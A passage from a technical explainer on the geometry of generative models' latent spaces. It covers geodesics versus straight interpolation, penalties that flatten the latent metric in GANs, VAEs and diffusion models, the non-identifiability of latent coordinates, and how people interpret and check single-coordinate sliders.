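Minimising length tends to mix properties together, which is the most serious problem for someone trying to understand a single property. Suppose that ageing a face and turning it are perpendicular changes, each of length 1. Doing one after the other gives a path of length 2, while doing both at once gives a path of length √2, or about 1.41, so the geodesic makes both changes at once. Even when the two ends differ in only one property, others may change along the way, as age did in the worked example.

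There is little direct evidence on whether people find geodesics more meaningful than straight paths. LPIPS reflects human judgements of how similar images are, not of whether a sequence shows one clear change. The 185 participants in Wang and Ponce's study rated moves along straight latent directions. The main experiments on counterfactuals, stylisation and one-way changes used automated scores and the researchers' own inspection of the images.

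To test this directly, researchers could show people two rows of images with the same endpoints, one from the straight path and one from the geodesic, without saying which is which, and ask them to describe what changes. Both rows should have evenly spaced frames, since otherwise people might prefer the geodesic for its pace alone.

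## Can a model be trained so that straight paths are enough?

Finding a geodesic takes a new optimisation for each pair of codes. Several groups have tried to avoid this by adding a training penalty that makes the metric G(z) nearly the same at every code, so that a straight latent line is close to the shortest path.

### What a constant metric achieves

If G is constant, it equals AᵀA for some fixed matrix A. The output length of a latent path is then the ordinary length of that path after every code on it is multiplied by A. This multiplication keeps straight lines straight, and a straight line has the shortest ordinary length between its ends, so every straight latent line is a geodesic.

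Any constant G makes straight paths the shortest, but the output can still change faster in some directions than in others. If G is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, a small step along coordinate 1 changes the output about twice as much as the same step along coordinate 2. If G = c²I, a small step of length s changes the output by about cs in every direction. A generator with this property is a scaled isometry, which preserves angles and multiplies all lengths by c.

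Researchers use two numbers to check how close a model comes. The condition number is the largest eigenvalue of G divided by the smallest, and is 1 when all directions are equally strong. The variance of the metric measures how much G differs from code to code, and is 0 when G is constant. A condition number of 1 doesn't make straight lines geodesics, even if it holds at every code. It does in the worked example, where the straight line from (0, 0) to (0, π/2) is still 11% longer than the shortest path.

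### Penalties on the metric

Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, introduced StyleGAN2 and trained it with a path-length penalty,

E (‖J_wᵀy‖ − a)².

J_w is the Jacobian of the map g from a code w to the pixels, and y is an image of random Gaussian noise. Backpropagation computes J_wᵀy as the gradient of g(w)·y. The target a is a running average of the norms of J_wᵀy, so the scale can be set during training.

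For a given w, the average of ‖J_wᵀy‖² over y is the sum of the squared singular values of J_w. The penalty is small if this sum is the same at every w and the norm varies little from one y to the next. For a fixed sum, the norm varies least when all the singular values are equal. In many dimensions, the penalty is therefore lowest when J_w is orthogonal up to a scale factor that is the same at every w.

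In W's 512 dimensions, though, the penalty evens out the overall scale much more strongly than it evens out the directions. With 512 equal singular values, the norm varies by about 3% of a, which adds 0.1% of a² to the penalty. If only 128 directions had any effect, they would still add only 0.4%. Varying the overall scale by 10% from code to code would add 1%.

For VAEs, Chen, Klushyn and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Flat Latent Manifolds with VAEs*, penalised the metric directly with

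η E‖G(z) − c²I‖²,

where η sets the strength and c² is the average diagonal entry of G over the batch. They evaluated G at random points on straight lines between encoded examples, and slightly beyond the ends. When they used only the encoded examples, the metric stayed distorted in the gaps between clusters. They also replaced the Gaussian prior, which pulls clusters together, with one that the model learns, because a flat latent space has to keep dissimilar examples far apart.

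The size of this penalty depends on the units of the latent space. Doubling every code and adjusting the decoder to match divides G by 4 and the penalty by 16, but makes no straight line any closer to a geodesic. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Regularized Autoencoders for Isometric Representation Learning*, removed the dependence by dividing by the average eigenvalue:

F = E Σᵢ (λᵢ(z)/λ̄ − 1)² = m² E[Tr G²]/(E[Tr G])² − m.

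Here λᵢ(z) are the eigenvalues of G at z, λ̄ is their average over all codes and directions, and m is the number of latent coordinates. Lee and colleagues also tried fixing the scale in advance by requiring every eigenvalue to be 1. This raised the reconstruction error, and changing the penalty's strength did not solve the problem.

F measures distance from a scaled isometry, not how straight the geodesics are. If G has eigenvalues 4 and 1 with the same eigenvectors everywhere, F is 0.72 and all straight lines are geodesics. If G has eigenvalues 1 and 1 at half the codes and 4 and 4 at the other half, F is also 0.72, but straight lines can be far from the shortest paths.

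Diffusion models need a different version of Lee's penalty, because their noise codes lie close to a sphere and the natural path between two of them is an arc rather than a straight line. In *Isometric Representation Learning for Disentangled Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Hahm, Lee and colleagues (2024) replaced the penalty's flat metric with the sphere's. A Jacobian through the whole chain of denoising steps would take too much computation, so they penalised one step at a time, and only the map from the noisy image to features inside the network. In their main setting, they left out the less noisy half of the steps, where the codes are further from Gaussian.

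Palma, Rybakov and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Latent Euclidean Geometry in Single-Cell VAEs for Manifold Interpolation*, adapted the idea to counts of RNA molecules in single cells. Their model, FlatVI, predicts an average count h_g(z) for each gene g and assumes that the real counts scatter around it with variance v_g = h_g + h_g²/θ_g, where θ_g is a constant for the gene. The metric is

G(z) = Σ_g (1/v_g) ∇h_g ∇h_gᵀ.

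A change in a gene's average therefore matters less when the gene's counts are noisy. The penalty is the same as Chen's, except that the model also learns the scale during training.

### Did the geodesics become straight?

Chen and colleagues made the most direct test. They trained VAEs with two latent coordinates on handwritten digits and on recordings of human movement, in which each frame is a list of 50 joint-angle values. For 100 random pairs of codes, they compared the output length of the straight line between the codes with that of a path found by graph search.

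| Data | Straight length ÷ geodesic length, no penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | 1.23 | 1.02 |
| Digits | 1.13 | 1.01 |

The curved path went from being about 19% and 12% shorter than the straight one to 2% and 1% shorter. Because these paths come from a graph search, the true savings may be somewhat larger.

The result was weaker with five latent coordinates. For the movement data, the straight line was 0.59 times as long as the path from the search, measured in latent units, compared with 0.93 in two dimensions. Without the penalty, the five-dimensional ratio was 0.47. Even with the penalty, the five-dimensional paths still took long detours, though a sparse graph may have caused some of them.

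In StyleGAN2, the singular values became more similar but not equal, and Karras and colleagues state that the network does not reach isometry in practice. *Prior Image-Constrained Reconstruction using Style-Based Generative Models* (2021) reports that the norm of the Jacobian, which measures overall scale, averaged about 80.1 in the StyleGAN2 trained for that paper, with a spread of 16.7, or 21% of the average. Directions also remain unequal when image change is measured with LPIPS features instead of pixels. If W were flat, 507 of its 512 directions would be needed to reach 99% of the eigenvalue sum. Wang and Ponce found that 153 were enough for StyleGAN2 faces, compared with 124 for the original StyleGAN.

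Diffusion models ended up further from isometry. For a model of celebrity faces, Hahm and colleagues' penalty lowered the average condition number from 497 to 180. This means that the strongest direction changed the features about 22 times as fast as the weakest without the penalty, and about 13 times as fast with it. The feature path along an arc was 2.67 times as long as the straight segment between its ends without the penalty, and still 2.50 times as long with it. Some of the extra length may be unavoidable, because the network may be unable to produce the features on the straight segment.

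Palma and colleagues tested FlatVI on 1,000 simulated cells with ten genes. They compared each cell's three nearest neighbours by straight-line distance with its three nearest by geodesic distance. The overlap was 0.66 without the penalty and 0.80 at the highest strength, 10. They conclude that a stronger penalty improves the match, but the trend is uneven, with overlaps of 0.63, 0.77, 0.67 and 0.72 at strengths of 1, 3, 5 and 7.

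### What flatter spaces improved, and at what cost

The image studies mostly report perceptual path length (PPL) as the LPIPS distance between the images from two codes a tiny distance ε apart, divided by ε² and averaged over many such pairs. Yu and colleagues use a sum over frames instead. The table shows PPL and FID before and after adding a penalty. Only figures in the same row are comparable.

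| Model and images | PPL before | PPL after | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, faces | 158.0 | 122.5 | 4.38 | 4.34 |
| StyleGAN, cars | 981.6 | 651.2 | 2.83 | 3.43 |
| Diffusion, small objects | 126 | 101 | 10.19 | 10.50 |
| Diffusion, churches | 2,028 | 1,559 | 10.56 | 12.10 |
| Diffusion, bedrooms | 4,515 | 3,809 | 11.95 | 12.02 |
| Diffusion, celebrity faces | 648 | 455 | 15.89 | 16.18 |
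| Latent diffusion, celebrity faces | 439 | 397 | 10.79 | 11.46 |

PPL fell by 10 to 34%, while FID got worse in every row but the first. StyleGAN2's FID for cars still improved overall, because later changes to the architecture and a larger network brought it down to 2.32.

A lower PPL means that images change less per latent step. It doesn't show that a straight path is the shortest route, and a generator that produced the same image for every code would have a PPL of zero. Karras and colleagues therefore chose a penalty that keeps the change at a fixed size instead of making it as small as possible. They wanted a smoother generator mainly to improve image quality. They suspect that training stretches the regions of latent space that give good images and squeezes those that give bad images into small areas where the image changes rapidly.

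Using the right geometry mattered more than using a strong penalty. On the celebrity faces, Hahm and colleagues' method gave a PPL of 619 and an FID of 16.60 when it used a flat metric instead of the sphere's. Making that penalty ten times stronger reduced the PPL to 441 but raised the FID to 30.28. StyleGAN2's penalty on the same model gave a PPL of 552 and an FID of 20.04. With the sphere's metric, the PPL was 455, with almost no increase in FID. In one example, the arc between two men passed through a woman's face before the new training but not after it.

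Flattening an autoencoder's latent space increases its reconstruction error. Lee and colleagues showed this by training models at many penalty strengths and plotting the error against flatness. On handwritten digits, their penalty gave a lower error than Chen's at the same flatness. When they used latent distance to retrieve similar celebrity faces, precision among the first five results was 79%, more than 10% better than recent related work.

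Lee and colleagues also found a way to flatten a space without making reconstructions worse. After training an ordinary model, they fit an invertible network i that gives each code z a new code i(z). The decoder first applies the inverse of i, so the model reconstructs every image exactly as before. In the worked example, a perfect i would replace z₁ and z₂ with the output's horizontal and vertical positions.

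Chen and colleagues tested their latent distances on tracking pedestrians through video, where the tracker has to recognise a person who reappears after being hidden. When the tracker used a VAE's codes to describe appearance, it confused identities 693 times without the penalty and 598 times with the stronger of two penalties. A system trained on labelled identities did so 585 times. This supports straight-line distance as a measure of similarity, but the tracker never decodes the points in between.

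FlatVI's tests do depend on the points in between. Palma and colleagues hid some of the time points in recordings of developing cells, then predicted the cells at those times with a method that moves them along straight latent lines. Adding the penalty to the same VAE reduced the distance between predicted and real gene counts by 3% in one data set (from 43.4 to 42.0) and by 6% in the other (from 103.3 to 97.1). Distances in the latent space fell by 26% and 21%, but each model has its own latent units, so those drops may partly reflect a change of scale. The best penalty strength differed tenfold between the two data sets, and Palma and colleagues warn that too strong a penalty can make the model fit the data worse.

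Straight lines in a flat model are also only as good as the distance used to compare its outputs. StyleGAN2's penalty compares pixels, and Karras and colleagues suggest comparing learned features instead.

### Surfaces that cannot be flattened

Gauss proved that length-preserving maps also preserve intrinsic curvature. A flat latent space has none, so a generator can be a scaled isometry only if the surface it produces has none either.

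A sphere of radius 1 shows how large the distortion can be. The distance from the pole to the equator is 1.57, and the equator is 6.28 long. On a flat map that keeps distances from the pole correct, the equator becomes a circle of radius 1.57 with a length of 9.87, which is 57% too long. For a cap that reaches only 0.1 from the pole, the edge is less than 0.2% too long on the map. A flat latent space can therefore be a good approximation for data that cover a small part of a curved surface and a bad one for data that cover most of it.

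When the images form a full sphere, an encoder with two coordinates must give some different images the same coordinates, because every continuous map from a sphere to a plane sends some pair of opposite points to the same place.

Training with a distortion penalty can change the surface that the decoder produces. *A Geometric Perspective on Autoencoders* (2023) points out that reducing distortion also reduces the surface's intrinsic curvature. If the data really are curved, the decoder then fits them less well. Lee's invertible network changes only the coordinates, so any distortion that remains with even the best such network comes from the surface itself.

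One alternative is to drop the requirement of constant scale. *Assessing local deformation and computing scalar curvature with nonlinear conformal regularization* (2025) tested a penalty that encourages the decoder to stretch all directions equally at each code but lets the amount of stretching vary between codes. Even curved two-dimensional surfaces have such coordinates locally. On celebrity faces with two latent coordinates, this penalty gave a better condition number than one for global isometry. But straight lines in these coordinates are generally not geodesics.

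Another option is to let the surface curve through extra latent dimensions. *Geodesic Calculus on Implicitly Defined Latent Manifolds* used an existing autoencoder, trained to be nearly isometric, on images of a toy cow seen from different angles. Rotations in space form a curved three-dimensional surface, and the codes spread over six of the 16 latent dimensions. Ordinary latent distance is accurate for small steps, but a straight line between distant codes leaves the surface. The paper therefore computes geodesics that stay on the surface, which requires the computation that flattening was meant to avoid.

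A circle has no intrinsic curvature, but a straight line still cannot follow it all the way round, so cycles are a problem for straight paths. Palma and colleagues assume that exactly one geodesic joins any two cells, which suits cells that develop from one type into another. They caution that this may not hold for the cell cycle, in which a dividing cell returns to where it began.

### Flatness does not choose the axes

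Suppose that a decoder g is a perfect scaled isometry, with G = c²I. Rotate the latent space by a matrix Q, so that the new decoder is g(Qz). Its Jacobian is JQ and its metric is

QᵀGQ = c²QᵀQ = c²I.

Rotating latent codes before decoding doesn't change the flatness penalty or a Gaussian prior. It also doesn't change the reconstructions if the encoder applies the inverse rotation. StyleGAN2's penalty stays the same too, because it depends only on the singular values of the Jacobian, which rotation doesn't affect.

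In a flat latent space of faces, one axis might age a face and the other turn it. Rotating the axes by 45° makes each one do both. A slider along either rotated axis still follows a geodesic and changes the image at an even rate, so testing for these two properties cannot detect that the slider mixes age with pose.

After flattening, the eigenvectors of G no longer identify the directions that change the image most, because every direction is an eigenvector when all the eigenvalues are equal.

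Hahm and colleagues argue that isometry helps to separate properties because it preserves angles. If age and gender correspond to perpendicular directions in the network's features, they will also correspond to perpendicular directions in the latent space, though not necessarily along the coordinate axes. Their score for separating facial attributes improved from 1.91 to 1.51 (lower is better), but it measures how well a flat boundary at any angle to the axes divides the codes. They still had to search for the directions that edit age and gender, using the local method of Choi and colleagues.

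## What can be read from the slider of a single coordinate?

A slider on coordinate i shows the outputs g(z₀ + t·eᵢ) along one line through the starting point z₀, with every other coordinate held fixed. The images therefore depend on z₀ and, less obviously, on what the other coordinates measure.

### What stays constant

Suppose a generator draws rectangles from two coordinates, the width z₁ and the height z₂. The first slider changes the width and keeps the height fixed. A second model uses the coordinates u₁ = z₁ and u₂ = z₁ + z₂ instead, and computes the height as u₂ − u₁. It draws the same rectangles, and its first coordinate is still the width. But its first slider holds u₂ constant, so each unit of added width reduces the height by one unit. In the original coordinates, this slider moves along e₁ − e₂ instead of e₁.

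The reverse happens with the second slider. Raising u₂ with u₁ constant makes the rectangle taller, just as raising z₂ did, although u₂ is width plus height. So reading a coordinate's value from an encoder and moving its slider can give different impressions of what the coordinate means.

The same problem arises with gases. Warming a gas by one degree takes more heat at constant pressure than at constant volume, so the heat needed is undefined until someone specifies what stays constant.

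A VAE's training discourages this particular replacement. If z₁ and z₂ are independent with variance 1, then u₂ has variance 2 and a correlation of 0.71 with u₁, so the pair doesn't match the prior. StyleGAN's W has no fixed prior to rule it out.

### The cheapest way to raise a coordinate

The slider is only one of many ways to raise coordinate 1 by one unit. Suppose the metric near some code is

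G = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]].

A step along the slider that raises z₁ by one unit has output length 1. If the step also changes z₂ by b, its squared output length is 1 + 1.6b + b². This has a minimum of 0.36 at b = −0.8, so lowering z₂ by 0.8 at the same time reduces the output length from 1 to 0.6.

The direction that raises coordinate i with the least change in the output is G⁻¹eᵢ, and moving along it gives an output path of length 1/√((G⁻¹)ᵢᵢ) per unit increase in the coordinate. This is the corrected gradient of Pegios and colleagues, with the coordinate's value in place of the classifier's loss. The direction matches the slider's when eᵢ is perpendicular to the other axes under G.

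In the example, the two sliders change the output in similar directions, only 37° apart. Lowering z₂ cancels the part of slider 1's change that slider 2 could also have made. The remaining change is perpendicular to the effect of slider 2.

Replacing the coordinate z₂ with z₂ + z₁ changes the length of a unit step along the first slider from 1 to 0.63. The shortest step that changes coordinate 1 by one unit still has length 0.6 and produces the same output, because it depends only on the values of coordinate 1 and the output distance.

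This independence doesn't make it a better slider. If the effects of two sliders are nearly parallel, with a cosine of 0.99, lowering one while raising the other reduces the length of their combined effect to 0.14, so the image hardly changes even though coordinate 1 rises by a full unit. The row of images shows that the two coordinates are nearly redundant, but it shows little of what coordinate 1 changes in the image.

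The change that raises a coordinate while altering the image least can also lead away from the data. Large GANs have many directions that barely affect the image, and moving along one of them can raise the coordinate. In 512 dimensions, though, a randomly oriented direction of this kind has a component of only about 0.04 along a given axis, so raising the coordinate by one unit along that direction alone would take a move of about 23 units, which is about the length of a random code.

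### Would the same coordinate appear after retraining?

A quantity is identifiable if every model that fits the data distribution equally well gives it the same value. The coordinates of most generative models are not identifiable. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that without further assumptions about the model and the data, no method can reliably recover the coordinates that generated unlabelled data.

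Their theorem covers priors with at least two coordinates, all independent. For any model with such a prior, there is another with the same distribution of codes and images but with the coordinates mixed. Let f map each code z in the first model to a code f(z) in the second. For a Gaussian prior in two dimensions, f can be the 45° rotation that mixed age with pose in the flat latent space of faces. For other independent priors, f can convert each coordinate to a Gaussian, rotate, and convert back. As *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) explains, every entry in the Jacobian of f is nonzero, so changing one coordinate of z changes all the coordinates of f(z).

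More data would not help, because both models give exactly the same distribution of images. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that the theorem doesn't account for the structure of real data, which may lead training to favour one solution over the other. The training method can also favour one solution. A standard VAE's encoder gives each image a Gaussian with independent coordinates, and after a rotation the coordinates are generally no longer independent. Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, cite earlier work which found that standard disentanglement methods succeed only when the encoder is restricted to independent coordinates, and suggest that this success may be an accident of a crude approximation.

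#### Distances that survive

Syrota and colleagues looked for quantities that stay the same when the coordinates don't. They proved that geodesic distances do, under four assumptions:

- The latent space is compact, which means roughly that it is bounded and includes its edges.
- The decoder is smooth and never gives two codes the same output.
- The decoder's Jacobian has full column rank at every code.
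- All the decoders under comparison produce the same set of outputs.

Take two such decoders, g_a and g_b, that fit the data distribution equally well. For every code in model a, exactly one code in model b gives the same output. Let A be the map between them, so that g_a(z) = g_b(A(z)). By the chain rule,

G_a(z) = J_Aᵀ G_b(A(z)) J_A.

A small step δ in model a corresponds to the step J_Aδ in model b, and the formula gives both steps the same output length. A path's length is the sum of the lengths of its steps, so every path in one model has the same length as the corresponding path in the other, and the shortest paths correspond too. The same argument covers angles, volumes, curvature and parallel translation.

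The first assumption is a technicality, but the second excludes many VAEs. It also excludes the earlier worked example, in which adding 2π to z₂ gives the same output. The fourth is hard to meet in practice, because two training runs produce only approximately the same surface. The theorem also doesn't show that the surface is correct, since two models with the same error will agree on the distances.

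Syrota and colleagues tested the idea by training 30 models from different random starts. They measured the distance between the same 100 pairs of test images in every model. For each pair, they divided the standard deviation of the distance across models by its mean. They used three classes of handwritten digits, with a decoder designed to satisfy all four assumptions, and celebrity faces, with an ordinary VAE that had 64 latent coordinates.

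Geodesic distances varied less than straight-line distances for both digits and faces, with t-statistics for the difference of −8.64 and −22.33, respectively. These values are far beyond what chance would produce in 100 independent pairs, but the pairs weren't fully independent because they all came from the same 30 models.

Straight-line distances may have varied partly because latent units differ between models, a difference that doesn't affect geodesic distance. Syrota and colleagues also computed geodesics with an ensemble of eight decoders to account for uncertainty, and this averaging may have made the results more stable.

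A distance can be stable without being useful. Syrota and colleagues give the example of a distance that is 0 between identical codes and 1 between different ones, which is identifiable but uninformative. The pixel distance between two decoded images is also identifiable, and far easier to compute than a geodesic. The reason to use geodesics is that they measure change along the generator's surface. But in the printed example of two faces, the geodesic and the straight line gave very similar images, so the better stability of the distances had little visible effect on the path.

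#### Relations between images, not meanings of axes

The theorem applies to relations between data points. If two trained models meet its assumptions, they give the same distance between two faces and the same images along the shortest path between them. Changing coordinate 7 can still have a different effect in each model. Even a geodesic that starts from the same face in the direction of axis 7 can differ, because the axis can point in a different direction on each model's surface.

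A direction defined by data avoids this problem. For example, the starting direction of the geodesic from one photograph to another corresponds across the models if there is only one shortest path. Syrota and colleagues propose looking for "geometric factors" that would be defined by how the data vary rather than by the axes. One example is principal geodesics, which extend principal component analysis to curved surfaces.

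A slider can still be useful if it works in only one trained model, such as a published copy of StyleGAN that someone uses to edit faces. But anyone who concludes from a slider that human faces vary along a certain dimension needs evidence that the slider would appear again after retraining.

### An even row can still be uneven in latent steps

A slider's output speed, √Gᵢᵢ, usually changes along the line, so equal latent steps change the image by unequal amounts. Choosing frames at equal output distances corrects this, as it does for any straight path.

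Suppose the distances between consecutive outputs at −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 1, 1, 6, 1 and 2, for a total of 12. Five frames with equal latent steps would be at −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3, and more than half of the total change would fall between the third and fourth frames. If the output changes evenly within each measured step, frames with equal output distances between them would be at −3, 0, 0.5, 1 and 3.

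Re-spacing selects different points on the same line. The new row needs labels for the coordinate values and the total output length. The coordinate values show where the slider had little effect, which the even spacing would otherwise hide. The total length helps to identify an idle coordinate, since a row with a total length of 0.1 can look as evenly paced as one with a length of 12.

### When one slider changes what another does

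To test whether two coordinates interact, compare the effect of moving both with the sum of their separate effects:

Δ = g(z + a·eᵢ + b·eⱼ) − g(z + a·eᵢ) − g(z + b·eⱼ) + g(z).

For small steps, Δ is approximately ab·∂²g/∂zᵢ∂zⱼ. This mixed second derivative is the rate at which slider i's effect changes as coordinate j increases. If all the mixed derivatives are zero over the whole latent space, the generator has the form

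g(z) = c + g₁(z₁) + … + g_d(z_d),

and moving slider i between two given values adds exactly the same change to every output, whatever the other coordinates are.

The metric can miss an interaction when a slider's effect changes direction but not strength, as in the earlier worked example.

A model can have interactions even when each coordinate has a clear meaning. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, created a set of curves called Sinelines, each the sum of a straight line and a wave:

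x_t = z₁t + z₂ + z₃ sin(z₄t + z₅).

The five coordinates are the slope, height, amplitude, frequency and phase. The slope and height don't interact, but the amplitude and frequency do. The effect of the frequency slider is proportional to the amplitude, z₃, so the slider does nothing when the amplitude is zero. A person who starts from a straight line could therefore conclude that frequency has no effect. Ross and colleagues' participants found changes in frequency hard to detect at low amplitudes.

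A training term known as the Hessian penalty discourages interactions. For one output number, let H be the table of its second derivatives, and let v be a random vector whose entries are 1 or −1. The diagonal of H always adds the same amount to vᵀHv, so only the mixed derivatives make it vary:

Var(vᵀHv) = 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ Hᵢⱼ².

Training can estimate vᵀHv from three outputs, as [g(z + εv) − 2g(z) + g(z − εv)]/ε² for a small ε, without computing H.

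Removing every interaction between pixels would be a mistake, though. A smile slider would have to add the same pixel changes whether the face was looking left or right. Even horizontal and vertical position interact in pixels. If a blob is centred at (z₁, z₂) and its brightness at (x, y) is

φ = exp(−(x − z₁)²/2 − (y − z₂)²/2),

the mixed derivative is (x − z₁)(y − z₂)φ, which is zero only on the horizontal and vertical lines through the centre. The position of the centre has no such interaction, since each coordinate moves it along its own axis. Whether two sliders interact therefore depends on what one measures in the output.

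#### How many starts are enough

Because of interactions, a single row can mislead even when the slider stays within the data. Suppose a label such as "smile" fits the slider from 80% of starting codes. Five random starts would all fit the label 33% of the time, and twenty about 1% of the time. These percentages assume random starts, so they don't apply to seed images chosen because they make an attractive row.

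### What people learn from sliders

Ross and colleagues tested whether people could use sliders, rather than only asking them to look at rows of images. In their interactive reconstruction task, a participant sees a target and a current output and moves the sliders until the two match closely enough. The participant can skip a target after trying for a set time. Ross and colleagues expected participants to do better when they understood the coordinates.

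They compared three models with five coordinates each: an ordinary autoencoder, a VAE and a model whose coordinates were the true factors. The data sets were Sinelines and dSprites, which contains simple shapes that vary in form, size, rotation and position. Fifteen people recruited online used all three models on each data set. The table shows the average share of targets participants matched.

| Model | Shapes | Curves |
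|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 15% | 34% |
| VAE | 51% | 63% |
| True factors | 75% | 83% |

Other participants did a task closer to reading a published slider display. They saw an output and decided whether one coordinate was low, medium or high, using either rows of images or groups of examples. This task didn't clearly separate the models. With groups of examples from the curves, people answered 81% of the questions correctly for the ordinary autoencoder and 65% for the true factors.

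Comments from a small pilot study help explain this. Participants matched pictures by eye without working out what the coordinate did. Some true factors were also hard to judge from still images. A phase near 0 looks almost the same as one near 2π, although one counts as low and the other as high. Layout mattered too, since people read vertical position almost perfectly from horizontal rows but struggled with horizontal position, where the shape moved in the same direction as the row. Ross and colleagues suggest showing such changes over time instead, as an interactive slider does.

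In a think-aloud study, ten people used models of handwritten digits. In models with five coordinates, only 20% of participants could label any coordinate of the ordinary autoencoder. Everyone could label at least one coordinate of a β-TCVAE, a VAE variant trained to make its coordinates statistically independent, but their labels often differed. For one coordinate, people wrote "thickness", "0-1", "closedness" and "2-0". Each label may have fitted the digits that person happened to see.

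Participants could complete the task without understanding the coordinates, because the interface displayed a score for how well the images matched. Some moved one slider after another until the score stopped improving. They used this method most when they couldn't make sense of the coordinates.

In *GANSlider*, Dang, Mecke and Buschek (2022) studied how 138 people reconstructed StyleGAN2 faces with one to ten sliders. The sliders followed principal components of the codes in W. Each additional slider increased the number of adjustments by an estimated 19%, and people also found individual sliders harder to interpret. Everyone did the tasks with fewer sliders first, so practice or fatigue may have affected these results. Dang and colleagues recommend showing at most three to five sliders at once.

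They also compared plain sliders with ones that displayed five preview images. Moving any slider updated the previews on all the others, because each preview showed how its slider would change the current face. Fixed previews would have implied that each slider always did the same thing.

With plain sliders, people tended to move away from the target at first, apparently while trying out the controls. With previews, this pattern disappeared, and people overshot the correct setting less often. Dang and colleagues found no significant improvement in speed or accuracy, although delays of up to 2.5 seconds in updating the previews may have affected the results. They concluded that previews helped people operate the sliders but were not enough to give them a deep understanding of what each one did. Neither study compared sliders that follow straight paths with sliders that follow curved ones.

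### Displaying the whole latent space

With only two coordinates, one can show the outputs from every part of the latent space. *Quasi Monte Carlo methods enable extremely low-dimensional deep generative models* trains models for this purpose. Their latent space is a square with a uniform prior, and each edge joins the opposite one, so a slider eventually returns to its starting image. Training needs no encoder. It decodes a grid of codes covering the square and adjusts the decoder to raise the probability of the training data, averaged over the grid.

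One can then calculate the Jacobian at every grid point and map its size. For handwritten digits, the map has ridges in the gaps between groups of digits, where a small latent step changes the image a lot. The map shows the square root of G₁₁ + G₂₂, which combines the effects of both sliders, so one can't tell from a ridge which slider causes the change.

With recordings of gerbil calls, the sound changed abruptly along a path across an apparent boundary and very little along a path parallel to it. A single slider row could follow either kind of path, and the full map shows which.

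Two coordinates can't separate more than two independent properties. The paper's model was trained on rendered scenes that varied in six ways. The colours of the wall, floor and object changed smoothly across the square, while shape, size and orientation followed increasingly irregular patterns. Such models also lose fine detail in complicated images.

A complete map doesn't determine the axes either. On this square, replacing z₂ with z₂ + z₁, wrapped around at the edge, leaves the uniform prior unchanged. The uniform prior therefore doesn't rule out the same replacement that made the width slider shrink the rectangle's height.

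Complete maps, like shortest-path searches on a grid, are impractical in larger spaces. A space with 512 coordinates has 130,816 possible pairs, and the grid for each pair still depends on the values of the other 510 coordinates.

### A procedure for checking a slider

The following checks apply to a slider in one trained model. Each can expose a particular way in which a row of images misleads.

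1. **Use several starts.** Draw about 20 starting codes at random from the encoded data, or from the prior if there is no encoder, and compare the rows. A label that fits some rows but not others describes the slider only from certain starts.

2. **Mark the supported range.** On each row, mark the values that the coordinate takes in, say, the middle 95% of encoded images. Also report each frame's distance to the nearest encoded image, which can reveal unusual combinations of ordinary values. This helps prevent people from mistaking the decoder's behaviour in an empty region for the coordinate's usual effect.

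3. **Space the frames by output length.** Print the coordinate values and the total length with the row. Decode extra codes inside the largest step to check for a jump that the original row may have hidden between two frames.

4. **Make two-coordinate grids.** Calculate Δ for the chosen coordinate and each of the others, then draw grids for the pairs with the largest values. These can show that a slider reverses or disappears when another coordinate changes, as frequency does at zero amplitude. Try larger steps as well as small ones, since some interactions appear only over a distance.

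5. **Encode the frames again.** Compare the code that returns with the code that produced each frame. If the chosen coordinate barely changes in the returned codes, the decoder may be ignoring it. If the whole code shifts, the frame may lie outside the data, although the encoder may also be wrong about unfamiliar images.

6. **Compare the row with a curved path.** Keep the two end images and compute a geodesic between them, with the same output distance and evenly spaced frames. If glasses appear halfway along the slider but not along the geodesic, the change between the two ends doesn't require them. Then start again from the first image and follow G⁻¹eᵢ, recalculating it at each step, until coordinate i reaches its final value. If this path is much shorter than the slider's, changes in other coordinates can cancel much of what the slider does to the image.
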